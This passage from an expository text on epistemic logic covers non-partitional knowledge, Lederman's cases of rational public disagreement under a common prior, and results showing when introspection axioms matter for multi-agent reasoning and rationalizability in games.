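If Ivy heard neither report, she would turn down Max's bet on both being good, because she would expect to lose 1/7. Hearing the reports leads her to accept it. At every state, she considers no more states possible than Max does and rules out at least one that he cannot, yet her information makes her worse off.

This cannot happen to someone whose possibility sets form a partition. She can always ignore what she learns, and the average of her expected gains across cells, weighted by the prior, equals her actual average gain. Ivy's expected gains of 1/5, 1 and 1/5 average 19/35, but her actual average gain is −5/35. Her expectations are too high because she counts the favourable state b as possible at a and c, where it does not occur, as well as at b.

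Geanakoplos proves that an agent does at least as well with her information as with any coarser partition, in every decision problem, if and only if her knowledge satisfies factivity and positive introspection and her possibility sets are nested. He interprets nestedness to mean that she may remember more or less, but always remembers things in the same order. Suppose that Ivy still ignores bad reports, but retains the second report only if she has retained the first. At c the first report is bad, so she retains nothing and her possibility set is {a, b, c}. She now declines the bet at c and accepts it at a and b, so she gains 3/7 − 2/7 = 1/7 on average. She still ignores bad news, and negative introspection still fails, but Max can no longer profit from it.

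Someone who foresees that she will misuse information has a reason to avoid it or to limit what she can do with it. Geanakoplos reads the story of Odysseus and the Sirens this way. Odysseus knows that the song will make him forget that the Sirens are dangerous, so he has himself tied to the mast. When he hears it, he wants to sail closer and never asks why he is tied up.

### Public disagreement among people with a common prior

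Experts often keep disagreeing even when they know each other's opinions. The economist Stephen Morris describes an argument that they must therefore have started from different priors, since Aumann's theorem would otherwise rule out their disagreement. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), replies that the theorem needs more than a common prior. Aumann's model also makes it common knowledge that people share a particular prior, update on it by conditionalization, satisfy positive introspection, and update only on truths. Lederman shows that if any one of these conditions is not common knowledge, public disagreement is possible even if all four are true.

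The first assumption matters even in a partition model. Evens and Odds want to know whether a number from 1 to 6 is even. Evens learns whether it is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, and Odds learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Evens's prior always makes the six numbers equally likely. Odds has the same prior if the number is at most 3, but otherwise gives 5 a prior probability of 4/9 and each other number 1/9. Whatever the number is, Evens's probability that it is even is 1/2 and Odds's is 1/3. If the number is 1, they share a prior and Odds knows that they do. But Odds can't rule out 3, and if the number were 3, Evens couldn't rule out 4, where their priors differ.

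Lederman's case against common knowledge of positive introspection extends the Magoo example to two dimensions. Clarisse looks at a rectangle from a distance and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. A fair eight-sided die determined which of eight outcomes she sees. In two of them, she also sees a card stating that the rectangle measures either 10 × 10 or 10.5 × 10.5 cm. The extreme rectangles are those measuring 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11 cm.

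| Outcome (cm) | What Clarisse leaves open | Extreme outcomes among these |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 10 × 10, 10.5 × 10.5 | 1 of 2 |
| 10 × 11 | 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5 | 1 of 2 |
| 10.5 × 10.5 | 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5 | 2 of 4 |
| 11 × 10.5 | 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10, 11.5 × 11 | 2 of 4 |
| 11.5 × 10 | 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 | 1 of 2 |
| 11.5 × 11 | 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 11 | 1 of 2 |
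| either size, with the card | both outcomes with the card | 1 of 2 |

Clarisse always assigns probability 1/2 to the rectangle being extreme. Her friend Walter, who knows how the experiment works but sees nothing, assigns it 5/8, because five of the eight outcomes are extreme. All of this is common knowledge. Accessibility is symmetric in this example, so axiom B does not guarantee agreement either.

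When Clarisse sees the card, she satisfies both introspection principles, but she and Walter still disagree because he does not know that she has seen it. Lederman adds that the outcomes without the card need not be real possibilities. Walter might be unsure whether human knowledge satisfies positive introspection, and regard this as a question for psychologists.

The possibility of false belief gives a simpler case. One person is certain of p whether or not it is true, and another gives p probability 1/2 either way. If p is true, neither has a false belief, but it is common belief that they disagree. Lederman considers this possibility perhaps the most intuitive explanation of rational public disagreement, since we often think that other people may be mistaken.

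These examples show that public disagreement does not imply different priors, but they do not show how often real disagreements have these causes. Clarisse's case requires a particular pattern of overlapping possibility sets, and the chain model shows that a margin for error alone does not produce it. Disagreements between experts probably result more from false certainty, or from doubts about how others weigh evidence, than from failures of positive introspection. Lederman also doubts that people have common knowledge as often as others assume, but he sets this explanation aside.

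### Mistaken reasoning or limited knowledge

A defender of Aumann's theorem can reply that models without partitions describe errors in processing information, not what people with a common prior can know. Geanakoplos presents his own models this way. He shows that an agent like Ivy behaves exactly like an ordinary agent with a partition and a mistaken prior. If we treat her possibility set as a signal, she updates on {a, b} as if it could have arrived at either a or b, but it arrives only at a, because at b she receives {b}. If she understood this, she would give b probability 0 and refuse the bet. On this view, she and Max bet because their priors about signals differ, and bets between people with different priors are unsurprising.

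This is a good reply when the agent has overlooked something she could have noticed. Bonanno and Nehring likewise classify Samet's and Geanakoplos's extensions as work on errors and bounded rationality. But the reply fits Clarisse badly because, like Magoo, she cannot work out exact measurements by reflecting on her poor eyesight, however carefully. Lederman takes possibility sets to represent evidence. If a person's evidence is what she knows, as Williamson holds, then Clarisse has updated on all of it and made no mistake.

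There is still reason to doubt that Clarisse should update as the model requires. Before she looks, she assigns probability 5/8 to the rectangle being extreme, and she knows that afterwards she will assign it 1/2 whatever she sees. She would pay 62.5 cents now for a ticket that pays a dollar if the rectangle is extreme, and sell it for 50 cents after looking. So she is certain to lose 12.5 cents, a loss she could avoid by keeping her original probability.

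Lederman considers a similar objection to the view that disagreement based on false belief can be rational. The objection appeals to the principle that we should adopt any probability we are certain we will later have. He replies that the principle holds only when we are certain that our later evidence will be true. That reply does not help here, because Clarisse's evidence is true in every outcome. So anyone who thinks that she updates rationally must reject even the restricted principle, and accept that a rational person can know exactly how looking will change her opinion without changing it in advance.

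## Which multi-agent conclusions depend on introspection

A modeller has to settle disputes like the one over Clarisse only if her conclusion depends on introspection. The agreement theorem depends on it, and so does the principle that a group that knows at least as much as another group knows that it does. But people who reason about one another mostly consider what Alice believes about Bob's beliefs about Alice, and seldom what Alice believes about her own beliefs. Ding, Holliday and Zhang's 2019 paper gives a way to tell whether axioms 4 and 5 affect an argument. The modeller writes the argument as a single formula, "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion", and looks at how the agents' operators nest.

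A formula is *agent-alternating* if, whenever one of an agent's operators occurs inside another of her own, a different agent's operator comes between them. It is *agent-nonrepeating* if no agent's operator occurs inside another of her own, even with a different agent's operator between them.

| Formula | Agent-alternating | Agent-nonrepeating |
|---|---|---|
| K_a K_b p | yes | yes |
| K_a K_b p ∧ K_b K_a p | yes | yes |
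| K_a K_b K_a p | yes | no |
| K_a (p → K_b ¬K_a q) | yes | no |
| K_a K_a p | no | no |
| K_a (p → ¬K_a q) | no | no |

Axioms 4, 5 and B are not alternating, but proving alternating formulas might still require them. Whether it does depends on whether the operators stand for belief or knowledge.

### The muddy children without introspection

Three children, a, b and c, all have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that she herself is muddy. Nobody does the first two times. The third time, all three say yes.

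To explain a's answer, let m_a mean that a is muddy, and likewise for b and c, and let ∨ mean "or". K_c describes what c knew at the first question, K_b what b knew at the second, and K_a what a knows at the third. The argument has five premises:

- Announcement: K_a K_b K_c (m_a ∨ m_b ∨ m_c).
- What c sees: K_a K_b (¬m_a → K_c ¬m_a) and K_a K_b (¬m_b → K_c ¬m_b).
- What b sees: K_a (¬m_a → K_b ¬m_a).
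- First answer: K_a K_b ¬K_c m_c.
- Second answer: K_a ¬K_b m_b.

Child a supposes that she is clean. Then b could see this and could have reasoned at the second question, "If I were clean too, c would have seen two clean foreheads and known from the announcement that she was muddy. She did not know, so I am muddy." But b did not know then that she was muddy. So a is not clean, and since she knows all the premises, she knows that she is muddy.

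The derivation assumes only that a child knows whatever follows from what she knows. The logic with this assumption alone is called K, and it puts no condition on accessibility. The derivation therefore does not need factivity or either form of introspection, although both forms of introspection hold in the usual partition model of the puzzle.

### Why introspection adds nothing for belief

Ding and colleagues prove that this holds for all alternating reasoning about belief. Adding axioms 4 and 5 to K, or adding axiom B, does not let us prove any new alternating formulas. The same is true if we start from KD, which also requires beliefs to be consistent, so KD45 has the same alternating theorems as KD.

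The proof converts any model into one where every agent has full introspection, without changing the truth of any alternating formula. An alternating formula that fails in the original model therefore also fails in the new one, so the introspection axioms cannot prove it.

The worlds of the new model are paths through the old one. Each path starts at the actual world, and each step follows one agent's accessibility relation, but no agent may take two steps in a row. Ordinary facts at a path are the same as at the world where it ends. If the last step of a path was not a's, a considers possible every path that extends it by one step along a's relation.

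If the last step on a path was a's, we can choose freely which paths she considers possible there. We reach such a path in evaluating an alternating formula only when we evaluate what a believes. The next operator must then belong to someone else, so a's own beliefs at that path never affect the result. We let her consider possible the same paths as before she took the step. Her possibility set is then the same at every path she considers possible, so both introspection axioms hold.

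For example, suppose a and b judge the height of a 50-inch tree as in the chain model, which we now read as a model of belief. At 50, a believes that the height is at most 51, but in the chain model she does not believe that she believes it. In the new model she does, because at the path ending at 51, which she still leaves open, she leaves open only paths ending at 49, 50 and 51. At that same path, b still leaves open a path ending at 52, where a leaves open one ending at 53. So in both models a believes that b believes that a believes the height to be at most 53, but she does not believe the same of 52.

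The construction for axiom B is the same, except that after a's step she considers possible only the path she came from, which makes her relation symmetric. In either construction, if every agent's beliefs were consistent in the old model, they are consistent in the new one.

Computer scientists have used a related fact to make reasoning cheaper for agents who do have introspection. Lakemeyer and Lespérance, in *Efficient Reasoning in Multiagent Epistemic Logics*, consider databases of claims such as "agent 2 believes that agent 3 considers it possible that agent 4 likes this film". In K45, which has both introspection axioms but does not require consistent beliefs, we can rewrite any formula as an alternating one with these equivalences:

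- Bel_a Bel_a p is equivalent to Bel_a p.
- ◇_a ◇_a p is equivalent to ◇_a p.
- ◇_a Bel_a p is equivalent to Bel_a p ∧ ◇_a p.
- Bel_a ◇_a p is equivalent to ◇_a p, unless a's beliefs are inconsistent, in which case she believes everything.

A program can then test whether one formula follows from another in K, without any rules for introspection. The order of these steps affects how long the formulas can become. According to *Knowledge Compilation in Multi-Agent Epistemic Logics* (2018), converting an arbitrary K45 formula into a form that allows fast queries can make it double-exponentially longer, but only single-exponentially longer if the formula is already alternating.

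The rewriting requires both axioms. Ding and colleagues show that with only positive or only negative introspection, two different situations can satisfy the same alternating formulas. A modeller who rejects either axiom can therefore use the alternating language to reason about what agents think of one another, but not to describe everything about an agent's own state of mind.

### Why factivity changes the answer

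The rebuilt model does not work for knowledge. In the tree example, a's possibility set includes a path that ends at 50 but not the path she is on, which has no steps, so factivity fails. If we add the missing links from each path to itself, we lose the freedom on which the construction relies. At the path where a has just stepped to 51, b's possibility set would then include that path. To evaluate a formula of the form "a knows that b knows that a knows", we could follow a's step to this path and stay there for b. The formula's truth could then depend on what a knows there, where we had chosen her possibility set freely.

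The same effect produces alternating formulas that separate the logics of knowledge. One of them is

◇_a K_b K_a p → p.

If a considers it possible that b knows that a knows p, then p is true. We can derive this in KTB in three steps:

1. By factivity for b, K_b K_a p → K_a p.
2. So if a considers K_b K_a p possible, she also considers K_a p possible: ◇_a K_b K_a p → ◇_a K_a p.
3. By axiom B, ◇_a K_a p → p. If p were false, a would know that her knowledge did not rule out ¬p, so she could not consider it possible that she knew p.

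S5 includes axiom B, so the formula is also a theorem of S5. The case of the professor and her colleague shows that it is not a theorem of S4. Let p be the claim that the seminar is on Thursday. p is false, but the professor considers it possible that p is true. If p were true, she would know it, and her colleague would know that she knew it. Her possibility sets satisfy S4, and her colleague's possibility sets form a partition.

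Positive introspection also has consequences of its own in the alternating language. By axiom 4 and factivity for b,

K_a p → K_a ◇_b K_a p.

If a knows p, then a knows that b does not know that a does not know p. This is a theorem of S4 but not of KTB. Suppose a judges the 50-inch tree by eye, to within an inch, while b has measured it exactly. Then a knows that the height is at most 51 inches, but for all she knows it is 51. If it were 51, b would know that, and would also know that a could not tell it from 52. So for all a knows, b knows that she does not know that the height is at most 51. It follows that no two of KT, KTB, S4 and S5 have the same alternating theorems.

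Something similar can happen for belief if we add both B and 5, although each is harmless alone. Suppose that at w, b considers some world u possible. By symmetry, w is accessible from u, so w is accessible from itself by the Euclidean property. So b's beliefs are true wherever they are consistent, and we can repeat the derivation above if we add to its first part that b's beliefs are consistent.

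### Formulas that never return to the same agent

In the derivation, factivity removes b's operator and brings a's two operators together. This cannot happen if a's operator occurs only once in each nested string. Ding and colleagues prove that KT, KTB, S4 and S5 have the same nonrepeating theorems.

The proof again builds a model out of paths, but now each agent may take at most one step in the whole path. For each agent a, we put a path in the same cell as all the paths that extend it by one of her steps. These cells form a partition. Each cell includes the original path, which is harmless because the old model was reflexive, so a already considered her current world possible. The new model may change what a knows after her step, but this does not matter because the formulas considered here never use a's operator again within its own scope.

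The premises of the muddy children argument are nonrepeating, since each has at most one operator for each child. So even if the derivation had required factivity, a modeller who rejected introspection could have used the partition model without worrying that the conclusion depended on introspection.

Ding and colleagues point out that nonrepeating formulas can express little, since with finitely many agents their operators can nest only to a limited depth. With a sender and a receiver, "the sender knows that the receiver knows that the message arrived" is nonrepeating. Formulas describing what the sender knows about the receiver's knowledge of the sender's knowledge already exceed that depth, and such knowledge matters when the two exchange acknowledgements. Nobody has yet found a more expressive, naturally defined language in which KT and S5 agree.

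An argument that is not nonrepeating may still be valid in KT, in which case it does not depend on introspection. A modeller can check by trying to derive it in KT or by looking for a reflexive countermodel.

### Common belief reintroduces self-directed belief

The formula C p, which means that p is common belief, contains no nested operators, but it is not alternating because it implies that a believes that a believes p. Ding and colleagues give formulas in which the individual operators alternate but introspection still matters.

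For negative introspection, the formula is

(◇_a p ∧ ◇_a ¬p) → ¬C(p → C p).

Given axiom 5, if a is undecided whether p, then it is not common belief that if p is true, then p is common belief. This is because at any world a leaves open where p is true, she must also leave open a world where p is false, so p is not common belief there. Without axiom 5, the conclusion can fail. Suppose everyone has the same beliefs and leaves open two worlds, one where p is true and everyone is certain of it, and one where p is false and everyone is certain of that. In the actual world everyone is undecided, but they all believe that everyone, themselves included, has made up their mind.

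Positive introspection makes a difference in a case with two agents. Suppose the following are all true:

- Both a and b believe p, and b believes that a believes p.
- It is common belief that b believes p.
- It is common belief that b believes that a believes p.

Given axiom 4, p must be common belief, because p is true at the end of every chain of links from the actual world. If the last link is b's, p is true at the end because b believes p everywhere along the chain. If the chain ends with one or more of a's links, transitivity lets us treat them as one. If that link is the whole chain, p is true at the end because a believes p. Otherwise it follows one of b's links, and p is true at the end because b believes that a believes p.

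Without axiom 4, two of a's links in a row can lead to a world that a can't reach in one link from the same starting point. Suppose a leaves open only w2 at the actual world w1, and only w3 at w2. Let p be true at w1 and w2 and false at w3. At every world, b leaves open only a fourth world, w4, where p is true and both agents are certain which world they are in. All the assumptions hold at w1, but a's links lead from w1 through w2 to w3, where p is false, so p is not common belief.

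These results concern finite groups. Ding and colleagues conjecture that positive introspection (axiom 4) would matter much less with infinitely many agents. They also leave open whether a formula that keeps common belief entirely separate from the individual operators can show the effect of axiom 4 when everyone's beliefs are consistent. Their example of such a formula gives all agents but one inconsistent beliefs.

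A modeller who assumes that a premise holds at every world of her model makes it common belief, even if she never uses the symbol for common belief. This also commits her to assumptions about what each agent believes about their own beliefs. To apply the test, she must instead state only the alternating layers of belief that her argument needs.

If she needs all of them, she can use *alternating common belief*, which covers "a believes that b believes that a believes p" and every other string in which no agent appears twice in a row. The theorem about belief extends to it because the rebuilt model preserves even infinite conjunctions of alternating formulas. Alternating common belief is weaker than common belief, but the players who watch the sailboat still lack it, because the chain of possibilities there alternates between Roman and Columba.

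For knowledge, the distinction disappears when there are two or more agents. If a chain contains two of a's links in a row, we can insert a link of b's from the middle world to itself, because factivity guarantees that such a link exists. Every world that the group can reach is therefore reachable by an alternating chain.

### Players who need no beliefs about themselves

Game theory offers the clearest use for alternating common belief. Here, a player is rational if her choice is a best response to her beliefs about what the others will do. One choice strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the others choose. A rational player never makes a strictly dominated choice. If she believes that the others are rational, she can also ignore their dominated choices, which may reveal that more of her own are dominated, and so on.

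Game theorists usually assume common belief in rationality, which includes each player's belief that she is rational. According to *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model* (2021), the standard assumptions of consistency and full introspection guarantee that a player believes she is rational exactly when she is. But the elimination of dominated choices does not require players to believe in their own rationality.

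Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, had already left introspection out. He calls a strategy rationalizable if a player can justify it by an endless series of conjectures, in which she expects the others to choose only best responses to their own conjectures, and so on. He considers only series in which no player's conjecture is directly about her own conjecture, because he thinks it "not meaningful to discuss a player's conjecture of his own conjecture".

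Ding and colleagues make this explicit by proving that if the players are rational and have alternating common belief in one another's rationality, they make only choices that survive the repeated elimination of strictly dominated ones. The proof collects, for each player, the choices she makes at all worlds reachable by an alternating chain whose last link is not hers. She is rational at these worlds by assumption. The worlds she considers possible there are reachable by an alternating chain that ends with her own link, so the choice each other player makes at them is in that player's collection. Every collected choice is therefore a best response to a belief that the others make only collected choices, so no round of elimination can remove any of them, including the players' actual choices. If the players also have alternating common belief that everyone regards the others' choices as independent,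 their choices are rationalizable in Bernheim's sense. The proof requires consistent beliefs but no introspection.

Shi and Naumov (2024), in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, apply the same restriction to groups whose members do not all believe one another to be rational. They draw these beliefs as a graph with an arrow from each agent to every other agent she believes rational, and none from an agent to herself. In one of their examples, a, b and c each choose a whole number from 1 to 10, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average of the other two's numbers wins. That target is at most 6⅔, so 7 is better than any higher number. If all three believe one another to be rational, each expects the others to choose at most 7, which puts the target at 4⅔ or less, so nobody chooses more than 5.

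Suppose instead that a and b are adults who believe c is a child who chooses at random. Each believes the other is rational but has to allow for c choosing 10. If c is in fact a clever child who understands how the adults think, she can do better. The table shows the highest number each player might reasonably choose after each round of reasoning.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
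|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anyone, if all three believe one another rational | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| a or b, if they think c chooses at random | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| c, if she knows that a and b think this | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The predictions depend heavily on what the players believe about one another, but the players never use beliefs about their own beliefs. Ding and colleagues suggest that twins may be an exception, because a player who thinks her twin reasons just as she does can learn something about her opponent by examining herself.

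Games played in stages raise a question about self-knowledge, because a player may have to plan for events she is sure will not happen. *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2022) compares players who can foresee what they would believe after any surprise with players who cannot. In its main example, Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe chooses whether to quit or continue. Isa is certain that Joe will quit, in which case Right gives her a slightly higher payoff. If he continues, she has to choose again, and she will have learned the same thing about him whether she went Left or Right. A fully introspective player would notice this and hold the same beliefs about Joe in both cases, while a player who never thinks ahead about surprises might not.

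Battigalli and colleagues prove that the difference does not affect which behaviour is rationalizable. If Isa goes Right and Joe surprises her, whether her next move is a good one depends only on her beliefs in that situation. What she would have believed after Left is irrelevant because she did not choose Left. Joe needs to predict only what Isa will do, and she may do it without having planned it. The result extends to several other versions of rationalizability, but Battigalli and colleagues warn that it may fail for theories that further restrict players' beliefs to suit a particular situation.
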